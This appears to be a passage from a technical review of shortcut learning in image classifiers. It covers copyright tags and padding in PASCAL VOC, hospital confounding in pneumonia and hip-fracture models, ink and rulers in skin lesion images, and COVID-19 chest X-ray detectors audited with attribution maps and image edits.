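$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros mean there are two groups. Groups of real maps usually have some links between them. With a weak link of 0.1 between maps 2 and 3, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second, called an *eigengap*, still indicates two groups. In their analysis of PASCAL VOC, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$ to compare classes with different numbers of pictures.

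A standard clustering method then assigns each map to a group. The user can also plot the maps with t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a flat chart, but this only helps the user see the groups.

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, SpRAy found four groups:

- pictures in which the relevance lay on a horse and rider
- pictures in portrait format with relevance on the tag
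- pictures with relevance on hurdles and other equestrian surroundings
- pictures in landscape format with relevance on the tag

Two of the groups involve the copyright tag, probably because it falls in a different part of the grid in portrait and landscape pictures. The groups therefore reflect where the relevance lies, and a person still has to identify what is there. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 cells gave similar groups.

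Lapuschkin and colleagues also clustered the photographs themselves and the deep network's maps, but neither clustering produced a separate group for the tag. The photographs clustered by the colours and layout of the scene, which a small line of text barely changes. The tag has a much larger effect on a map if the classifier relies on it.

SpRAy can also help in choosing which classes to examine first. A second eigenvalue close to zero is a sign of separate groups. When the researchers ranked the 20 classes by this value for the Fisher vector classifier, horses came first and boats second. They had already known about the tag and the water for years, so these two results show that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut, but not that it can find a new one.

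### The padded borders of the aeroplane pictures

The researchers had noticed nothing wrong when they looked through the deep network's maps for all 20 classes, but SpRAy found unusually large gaps between the eigenvalues for aeroplanes. Its t-SNE plot also showed a small, separate group of maps with relevance along the top and bottom edges of the picture.

The researchers added these edges to make the photographs square, because the network accepts only square pictures. They shrank each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side, filled the missing area by repeating the pixels at its border, and then cut out the central 227 by 227 pixels. A photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, for example, shrinks to 256 by 192, gets 32 extra rows at both the top and the bottom, and keeps about 17 of them on each side after the cut. In a photograph of an aeroplane in flight, the extra rows are usually plain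 blue.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the suspicion by preparing the pictures in five other ways. Four filled the missing area with a mirror image of the photograph, sky blue, a random colour or random noise. The fifth cropped the photograph to a square, so it needed no padding. All five lowered the average aeroplane score of the aeroplane pictures. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour did.

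Borders full of noise are unlike anything in the training pictures, so the network's score might have fallen only because the input was unfamiliar. The pictures without aeroplanes help rule this out. Padding them with a plain sky-like colour raised their aeroplane score, while noise, mirroring and cropping lowered it. Plain padding also had more effect in about 3,800 landscape pictures, which are padded at the top and bottom, than in about 900 portrait pictures, which are padded at the sides. This fits the maps, where the relevance lay mainly along the top and bottom.

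The evidence for this shortcut is in one way better than that for the famous copyright tag, because the researchers changed every picture in the test set, not just a few examples. The effect seems smaller, though. The network's outside-inside ratio for aeroplanes was among its lowest, so on average it relied mostly on the aeroplane. An average can hide a shortcut that matters only in a small group of pictures, and the clustering helped reveal it. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that such a network might detect many aeroplanes when a camera is pointed at an empty sky, though they did not test this.

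### The re-creation of 2026

Anders and colleagues repeated the horse analysis with ViRelAy, a program that displays the pictures, their attribution maps and the clusters side by side in a web browser. They first looked at the t-SNE plots, where the bird maps formed a single cloud, while the horse maps had several small clusters apart from the main one. Every picture in one of these small clusters had a copyright notice at the bottom, and the relevance lay on the notice. The other outlying clusters had slightly different notices. The pictures they reprint are by the photographer Lothar Lenz and come from pferdefotoarchiv.de, a German archive of horse photographs.

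Anders and colleagues acknowledge that the finding was already known, so they knew what to look for. Their re-creation still shows that the groups are easy to find again with public software, and that small clusters are a sensible place to start looking.

They also tested SpRAy on a cue they had planted. Using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, they trained networks to tell two classes apart after adding a small grey square to half the training pictures of one class. In the test pictures they put the square on the other class, and the networks did consistently worse than networks trained on clean pictures, which confirmed that they relied on the square. As expected, the groups that SpRAy found were considerably easier to separate than those of the clean networks for some pairs of classes, but this was not true for all pairs. A class whose maps do not fall into clear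 groups may therefore still involve a shortcut.

### How much the tag explains

The summary "a neural network recognised horses by a copyright tag" is partly wrong about the role of the tag, the type of model and the lesson about deep networks.

The tag alone cannot explain the classifier's score, because it appears in only about a fifth of the horse pictures. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 pictures with 50 horses, 10 of them tagged, a classifier that ranked the tagged horses first and everything else at random would have an AP of about 0.27. The Fisher vector classifier had an AP of 0.80, so it must have ranked many untagged horses highly as well.

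Even in pictures without the tag, the classifier may not have relied on the horse itself. Many of these pictures came from show-jumping events, and in one of the groups that SpRAy found, the classifier relied on hurdles. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that it would probably fail to detect horses in the real world. Their results support this for pictures that it classified by the tag or the hurdles, but another group of maps highlighted the horse and rider. A test on photographs of horses in an ordinary field would show how well the classifier does without tags or hurdles.

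The classifier that used the tag was not a neural network. The deep network in the same comparison did not use the tag, although it did use padding as a shortcut.

The comparison does not show that deep networks are immune to copyright tags. *Analyzing Classifiers* suggested that the Fisher vector classifier uses the surroundings to make up for its lack of depth, but the two classifiers differed in much more than depth. The researchers trained the Fisher vector classifier on the training part of VOC 2007, where about a fifth of the horse pictures have the tag, and tested it on the other part. They fine-tuned the deep network on VOC 2012, a later edition. If tags are rarer in that edition's horse pictures, learning them would have helped the network less.

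The network had also been trained on ImageNet before PASCAL VOC. ImageNet's classes include zebras and sorrels, which are reddish-brown horses, so the network already had features that respond to horse-like animals. Lapuschkin and colleagues give this earlier training as one reason for the difference. They also cite the small size of VOC 2007 and the Fisher vector classifier's separate lists for parts of the picture, which make it easier to associate something in a particular corner with a particular class.

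Resolution may have mattered too. *Analyzing Classifiers* notes that wool is harder for the network to detect because its input pictures are smaller. They measure 256 pixels on the longer side before the final crop, compared with up to 480 for the Fisher vector classifier. The same reduction would shrink the letters of a tag to about half their size. Testing whether the design itself makes the difference would require training both classifiers from scratch on the same tagged pictures at the same resolution.

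## Hospital markers, rulers and skin markings in medical images

An attribution map exposed the copyright tag shortcut, but researchers who study medical classifiers can also use other evidence. Hospitals record which machine took each image and which patient it shows, and researchers can test a classifier from one hospital on images from another. In the best-known medical cases, from 2018 and 2019, researchers found the shortcuts mainly through this other evidence.

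### A pneumonia detector at three hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) asked whether a network trained on chest X-rays from one hospital system would work at another. They used images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

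| Source | X-rays | Patients | X-rays labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate is so high partly because most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Its labels were also broader, because they counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

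The researchers trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that had already learned from ImageNet, on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both. They kept the Indiana images as an external test set. The AUCs for pneumonia were as follows:

| Training images | Held-out test set | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
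| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did worse at the other, though their lower scores in Indiana could have been due to chance. The network trained on both hospitals had by far the best held-out score. But when Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as for the networks trained at one hospital. Its higher overall score came from comparisons between patients at different hospitals.

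A ranking can get most of those comparisons right without using the appearance of the lungs. Zech and colleagues ranked the images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate and got an AUC of 0.861. The rates above give almost the same figure. About 91% of the pneumonia images come from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others come from NIH. If we draw one image from each group, the ranking puts them in the right order with probability 0.91 × 0.80, or about 0.73. Both images come from the same hospital about 25% of the time, and these ties count as half right, which adds about 0.125. The total is about 0.86.

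Even so, a network can score high on the mixed images without having learned to use the hospital as a clue. The network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.862 on them, although it had seen no NIH images in training and so could not have learned that the two hospitals differ. It may have responded to something that is more common at Mount Sinai, such as severe illness or portable machines.

Zech and colleagues therefore built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

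| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, held-out | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When disease rates were equal, the network did about as well on the Indiana images as on held-out images. As the rates diverged, the held-out score rose and the Indiana score fell. This is good evidence that a difference in disease rates leads a network to rely on which hospital an image came from. How much that harms patients elsewhere is less certain, because the Indiana images include only 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% confidence intervals for the best and worst Indiana scores overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730).

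The detector trained on the full pooled data from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, the highest of the three. But a developer who saw only the AUC of 0.931 would have expected too much of the detector.

### What gave the hospital away

A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of the Indiana images. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error in 6,254 portable X-rays. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so a network trained at one hospital can still use the department as a shortcut.

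The researchers made attribution maps for the network that named the hospital, not for the pneumonia detector. The last convolutional layer of that network divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. For each cell in row $i$ and column $j$, they calculated a separate score for hospital $h$:

$$Y_{ij}^{h} = \sum_k B_k^{h}\, X_{k,i,j} + B_0^{h}$$

Here $X_{k,i,j}$ is the value of feature map $k$ in that cell, and $B_k^{h}$ is the network's weight for that feature map and hospital $h$. Comparing the scores for the three hospitals gives the probability of each hospital based on that cell alone.

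In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells identified NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners contributed most. In some images, the maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side.

The maps of individual images make the token look more important than it was. The researchers subtracted each map's average from all of its cells to bring out the strongest regions. If 48 cells each score 10 points towards NIH and a corner cell scores 14, the subtraction leaves the corner with about 3.9 and the rest close to zero, although all 49 cells were evidence for NIH. Someone who saw only this version might conclude that covering the token would hide which hospital the image came from.

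The count of 35.7 cells may also be misleading, because each cell in the last layer responds to a much larger area than the square it occupies on the map. A cell over the lung may have picked up the token from a distance. Zech and colleagues suspect that the cells responded to subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images. Covering the token and running the networks again would have distinguished between these explanations, but the researchers did not report such a test. The token's role in the pneumonia predictions is therefore an inference from two different networks.

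The maps also did not show how the network told the two departments apart. The researchers found the reason by looking through the images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images were stored with black and white reversed and contained distinctive text.

### Hip fractures and the hospital's records

The pneumonia study had few details about the patients or how their images were taken. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, collected such details for 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 Mount Sinai patients. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. Five variables described the patient, including age, pain and whether the patient had recently fallen. Another 14 described how the hospital handled the X-ray, including the scanner, the department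 and whether a doctor had marked it as urgent.

The image predicted the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00, the scanner's manufacturer with 0.98 and urgency with 0.79, compared with 0.78 for the fracture itself. The hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

Badgeley and colleagues then tested whether the image classifier depended on these variables. They took the 207 test images with a fracture and chose about as many without one. With each round, they matched the two groups on more of the recorded variables, so that fewer of those variables could help predict a fracture.

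| What they matched | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the classifier did no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). A developer who had checked only for age and sex, the most obvious candidates, would have found almost nothing wrong.

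How much of the AUC came from the scanner is unknown, because the last round matched all the hospital variables at once. Matching the patients' symptoms had also happened to even out the fracture risk between the two most common scanners, so the scanner may have contributed to the earlier drop. The test used no attribution map, and the records cannot show where in the image the classifier found its cues.

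The design of the classifier also made this outcome more likely. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, ran it through a network trained on everyday photographs and reduced the resulting 2,048 features to ten numbers. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of these ten. A fine crack in the bone probably had little effect on any of them. The researchers say they simplified the training because they wanted to compare many models rather than build the best one.

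Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching for a stronger detector from the University of Adelaide, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. That model first cropped the image to the hip joint and kept it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and its training data contained many more fractures. However, its developers had recorded fewer variables, so the matching was less strict.

A classifier that uses a patient's circumstances can still be useful on its own. But if, for example, its score is higher because the X-ray was urgent, a radiologist who also considers the urgency counts it twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the classifier's score with the patient variables, using a formula that treated the two as independent. The combination reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from the image and the variables together.

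### Where the ruler story comes from

According to a much-repeated story, a skin cancer classifier learned to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer. The source usually cited is *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page comment on two letters about automated diagnosis. Roberto Novoa, a Stanford dermatologist and one of its authors, had apparently told the story a year earlier in an interview with The Daily Beast.

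Novoa and his colleagues had trained a network on 129,000 images of skin lesions, and it performed about as well as dermatologists. Novoa explained that dermatologists tend to measure a lesion only if it worries them. Lesions photographed with a ruler were therefore more often cancerous, and the network was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if there was a ruler beside it. Novoa described this as something the team had observed, and his account includes no attribution map, experiment with rulers or figure for the size of the effect.

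If a classifier labels lesions malignant more often when the image contains a ruler, that does not by itself show that it relies on the ruler. If 60% of lesions with a ruler and 20% of those without one are malignant, a perfect classifier that ignored rulers would still label lesions malignant three times as often in the first group. Comparing only benign lesions would help, but not enough, since the benign lesions that dermatologists measure are likely to be those that look suspicious. A convincing test would compare the classifier's outputs for the same lesion with and without a ruler.

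*Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021) used that design for scale bars, the printed rulers that some skin cameras add to their pictures. The researchers digitally added bars from several manufacturers to images of the same 130 lesions and ran them through a commercial classifier. This is the right kind of test, but it was run on a different network from Novoa's.

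Rulers are only one of many possible shortcuts in images of skin lesions. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) followed up earlier findings that networks could classify lesions from images stripped of clinically meaningful information. It reports a manual check of two widely used datasets for seven features the networks might be using instead: dark corners, hair, the edges of the gel used under the camera, bubbles in the gel, rulers, ink and coloured patches.

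### Ink on the skin

Surgeons often mark a suspicious lesion with violet ink before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether this ink affected a classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with it. They then cropped the marked images to the lesion, which removed the ink.

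In the table, *sensitivity* is the share of melanomas the classifier flagged, and *specificity* is the share of harmless moles it did not flag. The counts follow from these percentages.

| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

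The ink more than tripled the number of harmless moles that the classifier mistook for melanomas. Each of these errors could lead to a needless operation. The AUC understated the problem. It fell by less than 0.05 because the ink raised the scores of melanomas and harmless moles alike, which changed their order little but pushed many more moles over the threshold.

This is the most direct intervention test among the medical cases here, since the same lesions appear with and without the cue, and the ink is real rather than digitally added. The results from the cropped images are harder to interpret. The classifier flagged 14 fewer harmless moles in these images than in those that never had ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It may have removed other misleading details, or the classifier may work better when the lesion fills the picture.

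Winkler and colleagues also made gradient maps, which linked the false positives to the ink. The maps were consistent with the photographs but added little, because the comparison had been designed to test the effect of the ink. The researchers suggest, as a possible explanation and not a finding, that the melanomas in the training images had ink beside them more often than the moles did. That would make the ink a Clever Hans shortcut in the full sense.

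### Brain scans chosen by a radiologist

The way images are selected can also provide a cue. An MRI scan of the head is a stack of many slices, and some datasets contain only a few slices from each patient. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, argue that radiologists left information about the diagnosis in such a dataset by choosing which slices to include. For example, to show a tumour of the pituitary gland, a radiologist would choose a slice through the base of the brain, where the gland lies. The slice's position could then be a clue to the type of tumour even if the tumour were hidden.

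In several experiments, Wallis and Buvat classified the tumours with high accuracy using a classifier that had no information about the tumours themselves. They say no other paper using the dataset mentions the problem. The experiments show that the cue is enough to produce a good score, but they do not by themselves show that a classifier trained on complete slices relies on it, since the tumour might be easier to learn from.

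An attribution map would be hard to interpret in a case like this. If a classifier recognised the position of the slice from the eye sockets or the shape of the skull, the map might highlight ordinary anatomy, which would look less out of place than a copyright tag in a photo of a meadow. A person would have to know how the slices were selected to see why that anatomy predicts the diagnosis.

### Evidence from newer models

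The X-ray and skin classifiers above are several years old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of models now in use. Recent studies suggest that classifiers still rely on shortcuts, although most of this work is on other kinds of image.

In *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used Alzheimer's Disease MRI dataset* (2025), Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues tested whether networks used the texture of brain tissue to separate scans of 201 Alzheimer's patients from those of 159 healthy people. They prepared the scans in different ways, including a version reduced to pure black and white, which removes most of the texture. Networks trained on this version did about as well as the others.

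The researchers then computed LRP maps and clustered them, much as SpRAy does. The networks consistently used the volume and outline of the brain, especially the contour left by *skull-stripping*, a routine step in which software removes the skull from the scan. The maps thus helped to identify what the networks used instead of texture, which the stable accuracy had not revealed.

Whether the brain's outline is a shortcut is debatable. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so its size and shape carry real medical information. But the outline also includes errors made by the skull-stripping software, and these may differ between patients and healthy people. Either could explain the stable accuracy on black-and-white scans. Tinauer and colleagues favour the view that preparing the scans introduced an unintended cue. Testing the same networks on scans stripped by different software would help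 to decide.

The best evidence on large pretrained models comes from the pathology networks described earlier, whose features can be used to identify which medical centre supplied an image. Zech and colleagues had found the same weakness in a network pretrained on ImageNet, so pretraining on many medical images has not removed it. There is less evidence that it affects diagnoses. The pathology studies do not cover rulers, surgical ink or metal tokens, so a current model would need to be tested for those separately.

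### How much the maps contributed

The medical cases give only limited support to the claim that attribution maps exposed these shortcuts. Researchers found the shortcut in the pneumonia study through differences between hospitals, and the one for hip fractures through patient records. Novoa's team noticed the rulers, but he doesn't mention using a map. Winkler and colleagues measured the effect of ink by photographing each lesion twice. A map contributed most clearly to finding the metal token, but the network in that case had been trained to recognise the hospital.

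Attribution maps can miss some medical shortcuts because many medical cues have no particular location. A scanner can affect the contrast of a whole X-ray, and the strength of the magnet affects a whole MRI scan. If a classifier relied on such a cue, even a faithful map might spread relevance over the entire image or place it on the organ the doctor expects to see highlighted. Scanner records or images from another hospital are better suited to detecting these shortcuts.

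Testing on external images and checking records can also miss shortcuts. Zech and colleagues discuss pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A classifier could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It might do well at other hospitals, where doctors also use tubes, but fail in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated. The tube is visible and has a definite place in the image, so a map could reveal it even if nobody had recorded which patients had one. Maps are most likely to help with cues of this kind. Researchers soon had a chance to combine maps with external tests when studying chest X-ray detectors for COVID-19.

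| Case | Suspected cue | What first raised suspicion | What the map added | Confirming test | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (Zech and colleagues) | Signs of the hospital, including a metal token | Lower scores at other hospitals and very different disease rates | Highlighted corners and the token, in a separate network | Training sets with different disease rates at each hospital | Held-out AUC up from 0.739 to 0.899, Indiana AUC down from 0.732 to 0.641 |
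| Hip fracture (Badgeley and colleagues) | Scanner and other patient and hospital variables | The pneumonia study, and records that predicted fractures | Played no part in the test | Matching images with and without fractures | AUC down from 0.77 to 0.52 |
| Skin cancer (Narla and colleagues; Novoa's interview) | Ruler | An observation by the developers | None mentioned by Novoa | None mentioned by Novoa | No figure given |
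| Melanoma (Winkler and colleagues) | Surgical ink | The researchers set out to test ink | Linked the false positives to the ink | The same lesions with and without ink | Specificity down from 84.1% to 45.8% |
| Brain tumour (Wallis and Buvat) | Choice of slice | Unclear; the authors point to the radiologists' selection | The main argument does not depend on one | Classification without information about the tumour | Accuracy stayed high |
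| Alzheimer's disease (Tinauer and colleagues) | Brain outline after skull-stripping | Doubt about whether networks use tissue texture | Pointed to the outline | Training on black-and-white scans, which tests texture only | Accuracy stayed about the same |

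## Chest X-ray detectors for COVID-19

In early 2020, some places lacked enough laboratory tests for COVID-19, and researchers hoped classifiers could detect the disease on chest X-rays. Within months, they had published detectors with accuracies above 90%. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined whether such detectors rely on shortcuts. They tested their networks on external images, made attribution maps of the decisions and then edited some of the cues the maps had highlighted. None of the earlier medical studies had combined all three methods.

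### How developers assembled the images

COVID-19 was new, so no archive of labelled images existed. Most developers took their COVID-19 X-rays from a public GitHub repository, which Cohen and colleagues had compiled from figures in scientific papers and other online sources. In spring 2020 it held only 144 frontal X-rays. Developers took images without COVID-19 from older collections, such as the NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues had used.

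Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, describe several of the resulting datasets. Narin and colleagues combined 50 COVID-19 images from the repository with 50 healthy ones from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and reported an accuracy of 98%. But the Kaggle collection consists of X-rays of children, so a network could have reached that score by telling adults from children. The dataset for COVID-Net, a detector by Wang and Wong, had 183 COVID-19 images, 5,538 of other pneumonia and 8,066 of healthy people. Its healthy images also came from children, so Karim and colleagues added new ones when they reused the dataset.

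DeGrave and colleagues call this way of collecting images near *worst-case confounding*. In the full worst case, all positive images come from one source and all negative images from another. Any visible difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering, then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. The data lacks images that could expose the shortcut, such as a negative X-ray from the positive source, just as the horse example lacked tagged cars.

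In real datasets, an image's source came very close to determining its label. The version of the GitHub repository that DeGrave and colleagues used had 408 images, 312 of which showed COVID-19, and they combined these with 112,120 negative images from NIH. Ranking all of these images only by source gives an AUC of 0.9996, even though the 96 negative images from GitHub tie with the positive ones.

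### Diagnosing without the lungs

In April 2020, Maguolo and Nanni tested how easily a network could recognise an X-ray's source. They used four collections: the COVID-19 repository, the NIH images, the children's X-rays from Kaggle, and CheXpert, another large public collection. They scaled each image so that its shorter side measured 360 pixels, then covered the centre with a black square up to 300 pixels wide, which hid most of the lungs. They trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, to name the collection each image came from.

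With the largest square covering the middle of each image, the AUC for telling the COVID-19 repository from another collection was 0.928 for NIH, 0.987 for CheXpert and 0.993 for the children's X-rays. The network correctly identified the source of only 88 of the repository's 144 images. The AUCs were high mainly because it rarely assigned images from the other collections to the repository. Maguolo and Nanni describe the result as a minimum, since the square hid any differences between the collections in the area it covered.

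In a stricter test, the network trained on the COVID-19 repository and two of the other collections, then had to separate new repository images from the third collection. The lungs were still covered, so a fair test should give an AUC near 0.5. The AUC was 0.68 with NIH left out, 0.62 with CheXpert left out and 0.36 with the children's X-rays left out. Leaving out a source therefore made the shortcut less useful, but it introduced a new distortion. The AUC of 0.36 is worse than guessing, probably because the children's X-rays looked so unlike the negative training images that the network classified them as COVID-19.

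The experiment shows that developers could have got high scores without any information about the disease. It did not involve a published detector, however, and a network that can see the lungs might use them. One comparison suggests that some developers did get high scores without information about the disease. Castiglioni and colleagues collected their own images, 250 with COVID-19 and 250 without, and their detector had an AUC of 0.80 on an independent test set, well below the scores from merged collections. But their images may also have been harder to classify. In another privately collected dataset, accuracy was 97% for severe cases but 66% for mild ones.

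### The drop on new images

Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes how DeGrave and Janizek conducted their audit. Developers usually publish instructions for building a detector rather than the trained network, and the same instructions can produce different networks. The two researchers therefore audited re-creations of the published detectors, building a representative detector and varying it to produce hundreds of networks.

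Their main network was a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet, a design several published detectors shared. They trained it separately on each of two datasets and tested each trained version on both.

| | Source | X-rays | Patients | With COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | NIH, one US hospital | 112,120 | 30,805 | 0% |
| | GitHub repository, worldwide | 408 | 262 | 76.5% |
| Dataset II | PadChest, one Spanish hospital | 96,270 | 63,939 | 0% |
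| | BIMCV-COVID-19+, several hospitals in the same region | 1,596 | 1,015 | 100% |

Dataset I imitates the collections behind the published detectors. The researchers added Dataset II as what they expected to be a better case, because both of its sources came from the Valencia region and the same research team had published them. The 2020 preprint by DeGrave and colleagues gives these AUCs for detecting COVID-19, averaged over repeated runs:

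| Training images | Held-out test set | The other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The researchers describe the first drop as a loss of half the network's performance. This makes sense if we measure from 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, because the network's margin over guessing fell from 0.492 to 0.26. The same calculation gives a loss of about 60% for the network trained on Dataset II.

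The researchers then tested other explanations for the drop. They checked whether complex networks might be especially prone to shortcuts, but two simpler models did no better, with external AUCs between 0.49 and 0.70. The label also meant different things in the two datasets. Many GitHub images came from publications and probably showed visible signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. The AUC of the network trained with these labels still fell from 0.973 to 0.74.

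Even a network that looks for disease might do worse on images whose contrast or sharpness differs from that of its training images. To distinguish this explanation from a shortcut, the researchers had to find out what their networks were using, and they turned to attribution maps only at this stage.

### What the maps highlighted

The researchers used *Expected Gradients*, which replaces the single baseline of integrated gradients with many real images and averages the results:

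$$\text{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Each term in the average uses a baseline $x'$ drawn from the set $D$ of COVID-19-negative training images and a random point between $x'$ and the image $x$. The map therefore shows which pixels make the output for $x$ differ from the average output for the negative images. Drawing the baselines from the external dataset instead gave similar maps.

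DeGrave and colleagues also tested whether the pixels highlighted by the maps affected the network's output. In 100 images that the network classified as negative, they replaced the 10% of pixels with the strongest attributions with the corresponding pixels from an average COVID-19 image. This changed the output significantly more than replacing random pixels did. Like the patch replacement on the horse classifier, this is only a weak test of the maps.

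Some maps highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope. Many also highlighted *laterality markers*, left-or-right labels like the metal token in the pneumonia study. The style of these markers differed between the positive and negative sources. Other maps highlighted arrows and notes that appeared only in the GitHub images. In one COVID-19 X-ray, the strongest attributions were in the bottom corners, and in another the map highlighted only the diaphragm.

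Radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19 at the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. DeGrave and colleagues think these regions revealed how the patient was positioned and from which side the X-ray was taken. In the standard posteroanterior (PA) view, the beam enters through the patient's back. Staff often use the anteroposterior (AP) view, from the front, for patients too ill to stand. The view can therefore indicate how sick someone is, and it also changes how large the heart appears.

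### Turning negative X-rays into positive ones

A map can show where a network found evidence, but not what the evidence would look like if the diagnosis were different. The researchers addressed this with CycleGAN, a method that learns to convert images of one kind into another without needing matched pairs. It trains a network $G$ to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and a network $F$ to do the reverse. Two further networks try to tell the converted images from real ones, and $G$ and $F$ learn to fool them. To stop $G$ from replacing the patient altogether, the training also penalises the difference between an original X-ray and the result of converting it there and back:

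$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(G(X)) - X\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert G(F(Y)) - Y\rVert_1$$

Here $X$ is a negative X-ray and $Y$ a positive one. Comparing an image with its converted version shows what had to change.

The lungs became more opaque when $G$ added COVID-19 to an X-ray and clearer when $F$ removed it, which matches how radiologists recognise the disease. But the networks also frequently added or removed laterality markers and notes, and they altered the brightness of the image borders.

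CycleGAN learned from the datasets without using the detectors, so these changes alone show only what distinguishes the two sources. The researchers therefore ran the detectors on the converted X-rays. The detectors reliably assigned them to the opposite class, and the researchers concluded that the conversion had altered most of the features the detectors used. However, the conversion changed the lungs, markers and borders together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

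### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

To separate these cues, DeGrave and colleagues edited them one at a time. They swapped the laterality markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The detector outputs log odds, where 0 means a probability of 50%, and each row below also gives the corresponding probability.

| Edit | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray gets the negative one's marker | 10.00 (99.995%) | 4.37 (98.8%) |
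| Negative X-ray gets the positive one's marker | −13.86 (0.0001%) | −0.01 (49.8%) |
| Shoulders of a negative X-ray moved to the top corners | −11.24 (0.001%) | −4.77 (0.8%) |

The marker alone raised the detector's predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray from about one in a million to 50%. The positive X-ray still scored clearly positive without its marker, so the detector must have also used other features of the image, whether in the lungs or from another shortcut.

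The researchers tested the effect of shoulder position because of a pattern in the attribution maps. The maps highlighted the shoulders in positive images, where they tended to lie at the upper border, whereas in negative images the shoulders lay slightly lower and were not highlighted. When the researchers moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray into the upper corners, the map highlighted them and the detector's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose several hundredfold, though it was still too low for the detector to classify the X-ray as positive.

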